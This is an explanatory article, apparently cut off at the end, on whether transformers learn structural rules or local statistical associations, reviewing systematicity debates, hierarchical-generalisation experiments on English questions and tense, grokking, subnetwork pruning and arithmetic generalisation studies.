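# Whether transformers learn structural rules or local statistical associations

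## Rules, associations and inductive bias

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models (LLMs), which produce text, computer code and mathematics by predicting how a text continues. A transformer can predict well either by learning the procedure that generated its training text, such as the grammar of English or the method for adding numbers, or by learning which words and symbols usually occur near one another. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks learn such procedures or associations of this kind. The answer matters in practice because a network that relies on associations can score perfectly on familiar inputs and then fail on inputs that a person would regard as the same problem.

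### How a transformer predicts text

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. Its training task is next-token prediction. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. Modern language models go through trillions of tokens in this way, according to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*

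The network computes the probabilities using its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. The weights are random at first. After each batch of text, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) shifts each one slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the weights, so if the trained network follows such a rule, it is the cumulative result of many small shifts.

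A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions to a token's vector, drawing more from some positions than others depending on their content. A small sub-network then processes each position separately. In "The keys to the cabinet", attention can carry information from "keys" past the nearer noun "cabinet" to the place where the verb will come.

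A language model uses two kinds of information. In-weights information is what training left in the parameters, such as the capital of France. In-context information is what the model reads in the current prompt, such as an instruction or a few worked examples. When a model picks up a new task from examples in the prompt, its weights don't change. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) compared the two on synthetic data and found that the same networks generalized from in-weights information by rule, but from in-context information by similarity to the examples in the prompt. Pretraining on sequences that required a rule overcame the reliance on similarity.

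Many current models also write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the context for the next, so a model can apply a rule in small pieces. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) put the rules of addition into the input and trained language models to recite and follow them step by step. After training on numbers of one to five digits, with as few as 100 samples, the models could add numbers of up to twelve digits. This is good evidence that the models can follow a rule when they write it out, but much weaker evidence that their weights hold a rule for addition that works without reciting it.

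### Associations, rules and the range between them

A local statistical association is a prediction made from how often particular tokens occurred close together in the training data. Its simplest form is a table of n-gram statistics, which are counts of which token follows each sequence of n−1 tokens. For n = 2 the table gives the probability that token b follows token a:

P(b | a) = count(a b) / count(a)

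An n-gram table predicts the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it, so for n = 3 it uses the two preceding tokens. A table with a small n will tend to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", because a verb right after "the cabinet" is usually singular.

A structural rule is a procedure stated over roles or variables (subject, first operand) that gives the right output whatever fills them. The test for a rule is therefore whether it still works when a familiar filler is replaced with one that never occurred in that role. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2003) gives the example of f(x) = x in *Relations between Variables*. To find the output for 1111, one substitutes 1111 for x, whether or not 1111 has ever been an input before. On his account, looking up an entry in a finite table does not count as applying a rule.

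Reversing a list shows the difference. Suppose the training data contain three lists of letters, each with its reversal. One learner reverses any list it is given. Another stores pairs of letters from the training data, matching the last letter of each list with the first letter of its answer, and each letter in an answer with the one after it.

| List | True reversal | Lookup of pairs |
|---|---|---|
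| Q M Z (training) | Z M Q | Z M Q |
| T K B (training) | B K T | B K T |
| L D F (training) | F D L | F D L |
| Q K Z (new) | Z K Q | Z M Q |
| Z K Q (new) | Q K Z | no entry |

The two learners give the same answers on the training lists. Given Q K Z, the lookup produces an M, which is not in the list, because M came after Z in the training answers. It has no answer for Z K Q because no training list ended in Q.

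McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ten copies of a recurrent network (an older design that reads tokens one at a time) to reverse lists of letters. All ten scored 100% on lists absent from training, so they could not have relied on memorizing whole lists. Whether the result also rules out procedures that work only on some kinds of lists depends on which lists the test contained.

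A learner that only swaps the first and last letters of a list will correctly reverse any list of two or three letters, including letters it has never met, but it will turn Q M Z T into T M Z Q instead of T Z M Q. This is a heuristic, a partial procedure that works on a limited range of inputs. It resembles a rule because it applies to roles rather than particular letters, but it fails outside familiar kinds of input, as an association does. Rules and associations are therefore two ends of a spectrum, and much of what networks learn falls between them. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained to infer the rules of small artificial languages from examples. The model could pick up a new word meaning "repeat this n times" for n from 2 to 8, the range in its training data,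 though its accuracy fell as n rose. It could not do so for n = 9, or for n = 1, which only requires copying the input, so it is inaccurate to say either that the model has the rule or that it has memorised pairs.

### Many solutions, one training set

The three training lists fit reversal, the lookup of pairs and the swap equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the data are compatible with several solutions. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) point out in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* that this is true of every finite training set. A learner who hears a blue triangle called a "blick" may conclude that the word means "triangle" or "blue object". More examples would rule out some interpretations, but others would always remain.

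Marcus trained a small network to copy four-digit binary numbers, using only examples that ended in 0. People given 1111 copy it as 1111, but the network generally returned 1110. As Marcus stresses, this answer is defensible, because the probability of a final 1 in the training data was zero.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of several solutions that fit its training data equally well. In a neural network, it can come from the architecture, the training objective, the optimiser or the data.

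McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained recurrent networks on English sentences compatible with two different rules for forming questions. Changing the type of recurrent unit or attention could change which rule a network followed on new sentences. This shows that architectural details matter, but because the networks were recurrent, it does not show which rule a transformer would favor.

The training objective matters because next-token prediction rewards any regularity that improves the prediction, and frequent word sequences improve it a great deal. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which tries to understand language models through the task they are trained on, claims only that systematic behaviour does not come easily to neural networks. It accepts the proofs that they are capable of it.

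As for the optimiser, Marcus traced the 1110 error to backpropagation. The change in a weight is proportional to the activation of the unit that the weight leaves:

Δw = learning rate × error signal × activation

If the input unit for the last digit is always 0, the updates to its weights are also 0, so what the network learns about copying the other digits does not carry over to the last one. The result also depends on the encoding, since a network that represents the whole number as the activation of one unit does generalise copying. Chance matters too. McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained copies of one architecture that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The first word of the output matched the rule based on sentence structure on 17% of the decisive test sentences for one copy and 90% for another.

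Training data can bias a network towards one solution even when the examples of the task itself favour neither, because what the network learned from other data affects how it generalises. Griffiths and colleagues say that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. If they are right, results from small networks trained on a single task are an unreliable guide to how LLMs generalise, and describing transformers as having a single inductive bias ignores the effect of their training data.

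A network may not keep the first solution it finds. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on unseen inputs. Much later, after continued training on the same data, its accuracy on unseen inputs jumps. A test result therefore applies only to the point in training at which the network was tested.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

The philosopher Gareth Evans devised a miniature language that shows why knowledge of rules is hard to tell apart from memorisation. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) applies the example to neural networks. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker knows what the names and predicates mean and how to combine them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. No number of questions about those 100 sentences will distinguish the two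 speakers.

Evans proposed introducing a new name, z, in a single sentence, Fz, and testing whether the speaker then understands Gz and Hz. Only the speaker who combines, rather than recalling a list, will understand them. The alternative is to examine the speaker's internal states for signs of combination. Evaluators of transformers use both methods. The first works only if the two solutions disagree on the new test items, so even a large set of fresh sentences drawn from the original 100 combinations would not have distinguished the two speakers.

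### The dispute since 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Their central observation was that thought and language are systematic, meaning that people who can think one thought or understand one sentence can also think or understand closely related ones. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might understand only one of them, since one can memorise any part of a phrase book without the rest. If the mind builds both sentences from the same parts in different roles, understanding one automatically brings the ability to understand the other. A neural network has no such parts by default, so it could just as well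 handle only one of the sentences as both. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could at best describe how the brain implements a system of symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds always behave systematically. They never denied that a network can do so, though later writers often overlook this. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) accordingly distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that even flawless behaviour would not answer the 1988 challenge.

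Marcus argued that common neural network designs trained by backpropagation do not extend rules such as "copy the input" to units left out of training, though he rejected the broader claim that neural networks cannot represent rules. In his simulations, a recurrent network trained on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily" did not continue "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Later results make this limitation look less general. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Frank, Potts and colleagues report that simple networks need relatively little data to learn to judge whether two items are equal. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) links success on items absent from training to the training procedure and to how the network receives its inputs. Marcus's simulations also used networks without attention, so their results do not transfer directly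 to transformers.

Connectionists accept much of the observation but explain it differently. Smolensky (1988) argues in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and that the result can look like the application of hard rules at a higher level of description. The rule is then an approximate summary, so we should expect departures from it. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a recent essay in this tradition, adds that people depart from it too: adults who have just learned something new may agree with the systematic generalisation only 70 to 90% of the time. This seems a fair description of how networks behave, but "the network approximates the rule" is compatible with almost any error rate unless one says in advance where the approximation should break down.

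Both sides have new evidence. McCoy and colleagues report that they closely approximated internal vectors of seven LLMs with Smolensky's tensor product representations, which pair each filler with a role. Goodale and Mascarenhas maintain that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge is unmet. The two findings are compatible, because training may produce role structure in a large model although nothing in the architecture guarantees it. For someone judging a particular model, whether it has the rule matters more than whether its architecture guarantees it.

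### Two failures to explain

Models sometimes ignore a redefinition, which is an instruction in the prompt that gives a familiar word or symbol a new meaning. For example, a prompt may assign π a different value, and the model still calculates with 3.14159. It has used in-weights information instead of in-context information. The model may still have the relevant rule, since it can correctly multiply π by the square of the radius while using the wrong value for π.

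The other failure concerns conceptual invariants, which are properties or relations that a model treats as the same when wording, names, numbers or units change. In the artificial languages of Goodale and Mascarenhas, nonsense words stand for coloured discs, and the same rules apply to every colour. In each test, the model had to apply the rules to a colour that had appeared in the examples only by itself. On one type of test string, the model was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%, so accuracy depended on both the colour and the order of the examples, although the rule mentions neither.

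## Training on sentences that fit two grammars

The cleanest behavioural test for a rule uses an ambiguous training set, where two competing rules give the same answers. The experimenter chooses the two rules, removes every training item on which they disagree, and trains the network on the rest. The experimenter then tests the network on new items of the kind removed, to see which rule its answers follow.

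Most experiments of this kind use English yes/no questions. To turn "The zebra will sleep" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "will" to the front. When a statement has two auxiliaries, the hierarchical rule moves the one in the main clause, and the linear rule moves whichever comes first.

| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| The zebra will sleep | Will the zebra sleep? | Will the zebra sleep? |
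| The zebra will chase the yak that can laugh | Will the zebra chase the yak that can laugh? | Will the zebra chase the yak that can laugh? |
| The zebra that can laugh will sleep | Will the zebra that can laugh sleep? | Can the zebra that laugh will sleep? |

The rules disagree only when a relative clause after the subject, such as "that can laugh", puts its own auxiliary before the main one. Training therefore includes questions like those in the top two rows, and the test uses questions like the one in the bottom row.

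Noam Chomsky made this example famous in linguistics. He argued that children seldom hear questions of the bottom kind, yet all learners of English end up with the hierarchical rule, so people must have an innate preference for rules based on structure. Other linguists dispute how rare such questions are. Experimenters can avoid this dispute with a network by leaving all such questions out of its training data.

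### Questions and tenses

The later transformer experiments reused sentences from the 2020 study of recurrent networks by McCoy and colleagues. A small artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 75 words generates statements such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". In half of the training examples, the network has to turn the statement into a question, and in the other half it has to copy the statement unchanged. Statements with a relative clause on the subject appear only in the copying examples, so the training data never includes the corresponding questions.

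The usual measure is first-word accuracy, the share of test questions that begin with the main clause's auxiliary. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, one that follows the linear rule scores 0%, and guessing among the four auxiliaries (do, does, don't and doesn't) gives about 25%. McCoy and colleagues chose this measure because most of their networks cut sentences short or confused similar words, and so rarely produced a whole question exactly as either rule would. The first word was nearly always one of the two auxiliaries in the statement, so a score near zero indicates the linear rule.

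In their second task, tense reinflection, the model turns a past-tense sentence into the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", because the verb agrees with its subject, "zebra". A linear rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", gives "swim". The original verb doesn't show which form is right, since "swam" is both singular and plural. Training includes only sentences for which the two rules give the same verb form. The score is the share of test sentences in which the model gives the right form of the main verb.

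The second task is a check on the first, because a network might pick the right auxiliary for reasons specific to questions, such as the frequency of certain word sequences. A general preference for hierarchy should appear in both tasks.

### Early results favoured the linear rule

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of nine recurrent designs, which combined three kinds of recurrent unit with three attention settings (none, by position, by content). Eight of the nine designs did well on familiar sentences. On the decisive questions, two of the eight usually followed the hierarchical rule, with median first-word accuracies of 78% and 64%, while the other six scored between 1% and 43%. None of the eight exceeded 4% on tense reinflection, so the two designs' success in choosing the right auxiliary did not come from a general bias toward hierarchy.

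Only a network built around the correct parse of each sentence (its division into phrases within phrases) applied the hierarchical rule on both tasks, with medians of 99% and 94%. The same design had medians of 5% and 7% with incorrect trees that always branched to the right. An ordinary recurrent network that received the correct parse as brackets in its input had medians of 35% and 0%. On this evidence, the parse helped reliably only when the network's computation followed it.

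In a control experiment, McCoy and colleagues replaced the ambiguous data with examples that clearly supported one rule or the other. Both the ordinary recurrent network and the tree network then reached 100% first-word accuracy on whichever question rule the data supported. The ordinary network's earlier low scores therefore reflected a preference that suitable data could override, not an inability to learn the hierarchical rule.

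Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, ran the same test on small encoder-decoder transformers, in which one stack of layers reads the statement and another writes the output. Median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, and results varied little across ten random seeds. One of the recurrent designs they trained for comparison reached 32.9%.

The transformers also followed the linear rule on tense reinflection and on two new tasks. The correct negation of "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing" has "not" in the main clause, but the transformers put it by the first verb. In "The boy by the king sees himself", they overwhelmingly interpreted "himself" as the king, the noun nearest the verb. Petty and Frank found no sign of a helpful bias in the architecture, and concluded that large language models succeed with syntax mainly because of their huge training sets.

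### Longer training, and a different objective

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) challenged that conclusion in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. Earlier researchers had used early stopping, which ends training once accuracy stops improving on held-out sentences like those in training. Murty and colleagues instead trained for 300,000 steps. At the best network depth, average accuracy on the decisive items rose from below 40% at early stopping to nearly 90% for questions, and from below 50% to nearly 80% for tense. They called this late change structural grokking.

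Murty and colleagues also tested the effect of depth. They trained networks of two to ten layers, with ten seeds for each depth, and counted how many runs eventually passed 80%. Most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep networks succeeded rarely or never. Petty and Frank's transformers had three layers, so Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to both stopping training too soon and choosing the wrong depth.

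The two studies also differed in their training objective, which neither group had singled out. Petty and Frank trained their networks only to produce the output, whereas Murty and colleagues trained language models, which also learn to predict the input. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested whether this difference explained the disagreement in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*.

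Take "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", followed by a marker that asks for a question, and then the question itself. Counting punctuation and the marker, the sequence has 21 tokens, of which the last ten are the output. The language-modelling objective adds up the prediction error over the whole sequence:

loss = −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 21

The sequence-to-sequence objective that Petty and Frank used includes only the terms from i = 12 to 21. Ahuja and colleagues compared these two objectives with three others. Prefix language modelling uses a single stack of layers, as a language model does, but counts only errors in the output. In classification, the network picks the right auxiliary out of four. In cloze completion, it fills blanks in the question where an auxiliary might appear.

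They trained transformers from scratch on English questions, German questions, passives, tense reinflection and a simpler agreement task, with five random seeds for each combination of task and training objective. Nearly all the networks were close to perfect on sentences like those in training. In all five tasks, only the language modelling objective gave high accuracy on the test sentences that distinguish the two grammars. Its accuracy averaged about 76% on English questions and on tense reinflection, and some runs reached 100%.

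The other four objectives succeeded only on particular tasks at best. Ahuja and colleagues varied the number of layers and attention heads and the vector size, but none of these objectives matched language modelling on English questions at any setting. The closest was a 12-layer prefix model, which averaged 60% and generalised perfectly in three of five runs. The sequence-to-sequence networks also trained for 300,000 steps, so early stopping cannot fully explain Petty and Frank's result.

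Recurrent networks show the effect too. When Ahuja and colleagues trained one as a language model, it generalised hierarchically on the question task, while the same kind of network trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective did not. This weakens the earlier conclusion that hierarchical generalisation may require a tree-shaped architecture. However, the rerun covered only the question task and not tense reinflection, on which every ordinary recurrent network had failed.

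The copying examples are a likely reason that predicting the input helps. An encoder-decoder network can get these right by repeating the statement word for word. A language model has to predict the statement before there is anything to copy, including whether "do" or "does" follows "the newts who don't fly", and identifying the subject noun helps with that prediction. This can't be the full explanation, because with some settings the prefix models, which receive no error signal from the input, did as well as language models on German questions and passives.

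### When the hierarchical grammar is the simpler one

Ahuja and colleagues argue that the comparison should be between whole grammars, not just their rules for forming questions. The linear rule for questions looks simpler than the hierarchical one, but a language model has to account for every word in the sentence, and a grammar that does so may be simpler if it is hierarchical. A preference for hierarchy may therefore need no special explanation.

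They tested the idea on the agreement task, in which the model completes "my zebra by the yaks" with "swims" or "swim". They wrote a context-free grammar, which builds phrases inside phrases and makes each verb agree with its subject. They also wrote a regular grammar, which generates a sentence from left to right, keeping track only of its current state, and makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. Bayes' rule gives each grammar G a score for the data D:

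p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) × p(G)

The likelihood p(D | G) measures how well the grammar fits the data. The prior p(G) is higher for simpler grammars, because each additional category or rule lowers it. Ahuja and colleagues also scored a flat grammar, which lists the training sentences, and a one-state grammar, which lets any kind of word follow any other. The data were sentence types, such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb", and included only types that both the hierarchical and the regular grammar allow.

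| Grammar | Log prior, 120 types | Log likelihood, 120 types | Log posterior, 120 types | Log posterior, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free (hierarchical) | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Regular (linear) | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Flat (memorised list) | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

Scores closer to zero are better. On the diverse data set, the regular grammar fits slightly better than the context-free grammar, but its penalty for complexity is far larger. It needs 63 rules, while the context-free grammar needs only 38 because it can use the same noun-phrase rules wherever a noun phrase occurs. On the small data set of 12 types, the one-state grammar scores best, because the sentences vary too little for phrase rules to improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty.

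The transformers' behaviour matched these scores. Networks trained on 50,000 sentences of the 120 types chose the hierarchically correct verb almost 100% of the time. Networks trained on the same number of sentences of only 12 types chose it about 50% of the time, so they followed neither rule more often than the other.

Ahuja and colleagues tried 49 variants of the prior and found that the ranking of the grammars did not depend on its exact form. The size of the gap is less certain, because an automatic search found much more compact versions of their hand-written grammars, and these reduced the hierarchical grammar's lead on the diverse data from 229 log units to 67. The comparison also covers only two data sets and one task. Ahuja and colleagues call the result a correlation and don't claim that the networks contain either grammar. The diverse data set, unlike the small one, contains relative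 clauses, so its sentences may favour the hierarchical rule for reasons other than the simplicity of the grammar that describes them.

### Two rules in one network

A score of 30% on the decisive questions could suggest that a language model has partly learned the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues examined a model with that score, 15,000 steps into its training, by pruning it. They attached a gate to each attention head (one of the parallel attention mechanisms within a layer), froze the original weights, and trained only the gates, each of which ended up fully open or fully closed.

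The same network contained a working subnetwork for each rule. Training the gates on 100 of the decisive questions left a set of heads that scored 100% on the decisive set. Training the gates to do well on the ambiguous data and badly on those questions then left a different set of heads, which scored 100% on familiar questions and 0% on the decisive ones, as the linear rule would.

Pruning on the answers could in principle create the behaviour it is meant to find. As a control, Ahuja and colleagues pruned networks with random weights, and their accuracy never rose above the 25% expected from guessing. Training had therefore put something into the weights that the gates could isolate, though this does not prove that the full network used those heads as a unit.

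In Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, pruning could recover the linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5% on the decisive questions. Both remained recoverable for most of the training, even as the full network came to follow the hierarchical rule. In networks with a single attention head per layer, pruning found neither subnetwork, although those networks averaged about 70% on the decisive questions. The researchers have no explanation for that result.

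For an evaluator, this means a network can contain a complete rule that its answers mostly do not reflect, and may still contain the competing rule even when its answers are good. A later section explains why one rule overtakes the other late in training.

### The mix of sentences and the random seed

All these studies looked for the source of the preference in the network or its objective. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) looked for it in the copying examples, which had seemed a harmless addition because they never show how to form a question.

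The copied statements come in two kinds. In a right-branching sentence, such as "the zebra does chase the yak that does laugh", each verb closely follows its subject, so a table of word pairs is enough to get agreement right. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as "the zebra that does laugh does sleep", a clause of variable length separates the subject from its verb, so short n-grams work badly and tracking the phrase structure helps.

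Qin and colleagues kept the question examples fixed, varied the copied statements, and trained 50 networks on each version, each with a different random seed. All the networks were perfect on familiar questions. None of the 50 trained without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule.

Small changes to the mix had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made hierarchical generalisation much less likely. Networks whose copied statements were 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded scored 0%, so they had learned the linear rule. Networks trained without that 1% scored about 25%, the same as guessing, so they had learned neither rule for a type of sentence absent from their training data.

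Tense reinflection showed a similar pattern. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most networks did worse than chance on the decisive right-branching sentences. At 50%, most networks followed the hierarchical rule.

With mixed data, the random seed often decided the outcome. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on the decisive questions every 2,000 steps and calculated how much it changed on average from one measurement to the next:

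TV = (1/|T|) × Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here Accₜ is the accuracy at measurement t, and |T| is the number of measurements. Stable runs, those with a low value, ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy. The others swung between the rules, some until training ended. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used the same task with 80 seeds per configuration and networks of three to six layers, and likewise describes hierarchical generalisation as bimodal, with runs clustering at two levels of performance. An average such as the 76% that Ahuja and colleagues report may therefore match hardly any individual network.

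The variety of training sentences also mattered, separately from their kind. Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct sentence structures among 50,000 centre-embedded statements. With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the networks learned no general rule. Between five and twenty, training was unstable, and with fifty or more, the networks reliably adopted the hierarchical rule. Networks that had copied only one structure learned a heuristic, applying the hierarchical rule to questions whose structure resembled it and guessing on the rest.

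These results suggest another possible explanation for the Bayesian comparison, because only the diverse data set contained relative clauses. Qin and colleagues also object that a simplicity argument doesn't explain why hierarchical generalisation comes late in training or varies between random seeds. Their own networks were small and trained on artificial sentences, and they caution that the findings may not apply to larger models trained on many tasks.

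### What a score can hide

Stopping training early is the best-documented way to misread the test. On the original question data, every run that Qin and colleagues tracked scored 0% on the decisive questions soon after its training loss had levelled off, and improved only later. Anyone testing at that point would have concluded that all the networks followed the linear rule. Accuracy on familiar questions would not reveal the mistake, because it is already perfect by then. One late success is not conclusive either, because accuracy on the decisive questions keeps fluctuating in some runs. Distinguishing a settled rule from a passing one requires testing each of several seeds at many points in training.

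First-word accuracy also gives full marks to questions like "Will the zebra that can laugh will sleep?", in which the network has copied the auxiliary without removing it from its original position. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, the tree network produced 69% of the decisive questions correctly in full, while every other design was close to zero, including those with high first-word scores. Murty and colleagues also scored questions by their first word, as did Ahuja and colleagues, so their results show that a transformer can pick the right auxiliary, but not that it can form the whole question.

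A network may also follow a third rule that gives the same answers as the hierarchical one on the test items. In tense reinflection, making the verb agree with the first noun gives the right main verb every time. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that their sequence-to-sequence networks, which did well on this task, hadn't learned the hierarchical rule. For the simpler agreement task, they therefore checked every verb in the sentence. Making every verb agree with the first noun scores only 33% on that measure, and their language models did substantially better.

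A model could use a similar shortcut in the question task by skipping any auxiliary that directly follows "who" or "that" and moving the next one. This works for "the zebra that can laugh will sleep" but fails for "the zebra that the yak can see will sleep". Qin and colleagues scored these two kinds of sentence separately and found that networks trained on centre-embedded statements favoured the hierarchical rule on both, so the shortcut is unlikely to explain their results.

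### When the training data give the answer away

The test measures a preference only if every training example fits both rules. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, the network generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and pruning no longer found a subnetwork for the linear rule. Because the added examples ruled out the linear rule, that network's high score is not evidence about its inductive bias.

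Sentences that fit only one of the two grammars can get into the training data unnoticed. McCoy and colleagues trained a recurrent network on ambiguous tense data together with question data that clearly supported the hierarchical rule, to test whether one task would influence the other. After they changed the tense sentences to include auxiliaries, accuracy on tense rose to 99%, compared with 4% for a network trained on tense alone. They concluded that this apparent transfer of a hierarchical preference from questions to tense was probably spurious, because the question data also contained statements such as "my zebras by the yak do read", in which the verb agrees with the subject and not with the nearest noun. They had kept sentences of this type out of the tense data.

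Pretrained models raise the same difficulty on a far larger scale. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen pretrained transformers on either Wikipedia or CHILDES, a collection of conversations with young children, and then trained them on the ambiguous question task. According to Ahuja and colleagues, pretraining on either corpus led the models to prefer the hierarchical rule, but CHILDES did so with orders of magnitude less text. In a related study, Mueller and colleagues gave language models the task through examples in the prompt. Performance varied widely, and models trained on code generalised better.

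These studies are good evidence that pretraining can lead a transformer to the hierarchical rule, but weaker evidence about how it does so. As Petty and Frank point out, success after training on a vast corpus may reflect either a bias of the network or patterns it learned directly from the corpus. Unless researchers remove every question like "Will the zebra that can laugh sleep?" from the pretraining text, the model may have already seen examples of the correct form.

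## Withholding combinations and changing irrelevant details

Researchers can't remove every question of a certain kind from the text a large language model has already learned from, so two other tests require less control over training. The first withholds a range of cases from fine-tuning, a later, smaller round of training on one task, and checks whether accuracy falls on those cases. The second leaves the model unchanged and alters details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the names in a word problem.

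### A square missing from the addition table

The sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 can be arranged in a 100-by-100 table. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Yi Hu and colleagues withheld a square from the middle of this table, the 441 sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on the rest. If the model had learned to add, it should get the withheld sums right as often as any others, but if it relied on similar sums, it should do worse towards the centre of the square, where the nearest training examples are farther away.

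GPT-2 did do worse in the middle of the square, though it easily handled the missing sums near the edge. Too little data cannot be the reason, because the fine-tuning set held over 95% of the table, and GPT-2 reached 100% accuracy when it trained on a random 70% of the sums, which left every test sum with close neighbours in the training data. Accuracy also dropped in the middle when the researchers moved the square, extended the table to larger numbers, switched to base 9, or fine-tuned the larger models Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

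The result depends on the size of the square. GPT-2 got every missing sum right when the square's sides were 10 instead of 20, and that test alone would have suggested that it could add. A small gap is a weak test because a model can fill it from the surrounding cases.

Longer training did not remove the problem. Other researchers had seen networks grok a general method for modular addition, where totals wrap round at a fixed number as hours do on a clock. Hu and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with part of the addition table missing. Accuracy on the missing part rose late in training but stayed far below accuracy on the training data.

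They also trained GPT-2 to write out its working column by column before the answer. Accuracy on the larger squares rose sharply, and the remaining errors followed a different pattern. The model could now solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum needs 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and no training example contained that step, since any two numbers in the forties fall inside the missing square.

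Hu and colleagues conclude that the model only recites steps it has seen. That seems slightly too harsh, because the column method needs a table of only 200 entries (two digits and a carry of 0 or 1), and anyone who had memorised the table with one entry missing would also get stuck. But someone who understood the carry as one more number to add could work out 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4. The model had a heuristic, the column method with some entries missing, and could not work out the missing entries.

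### Fragments of familiar calculations

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, had already proposed that transformers solve long calculations by matching fragments of calculations they have seen. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes as those in its training data but failed on larger ones, whether or not it wrote out its working. Training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off did not produce grokking.

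To look for fragments, they drew each calculation as a graph in which every intermediate result points to the results that depend on it. For 7 × 49, the steps are 7 × 9 = 63, 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34, where the 6 is carried from 63, and the answer is 343. The problem 7 × 149 contains all of these steps, so a model trained on it has seen the whole fragment. Fragments of test problems that the models got right appeared significantly more often in the training data than fragments of those they got wrong.

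This is a correlation, and common fragments may be easier for some other reason, so Hu and colleagues call the evidence indirect. Their missing-square experiment tests the same idea by removing the cases from the training data. The explanation is more credible because the two studies agree.

Dziri and colleagues also explain how a model can get part of an answer right without doing the calculation. They measure how far some input digits X determine an output digit Y:

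relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output digit, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so knowing those digits removes all the uncertainty and the ratio is 1. The first digit of the product also correlates strongly with the first digits of the factors, and the models learned both patterns.

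A correct answer that follows written steps does not show that the model used those steps to reach it. When a model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size absent from its training, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one error in the steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of these products during pretraining.

### Learning a sum from the largest digit down

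The school method for adding 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 starts with the units, because each column needs the carry from the column to its right. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a million sums of this form and measured the error in each digit of the answer throughout training. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units.

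To test whether the networks learned the thousands digit first because they wrote from left to right and had to produce it first, the researchers reversed the answers, so that 1740 became 0471 and the units came first. The networks still learned the thousands digit first, and they took longer to learn overall.

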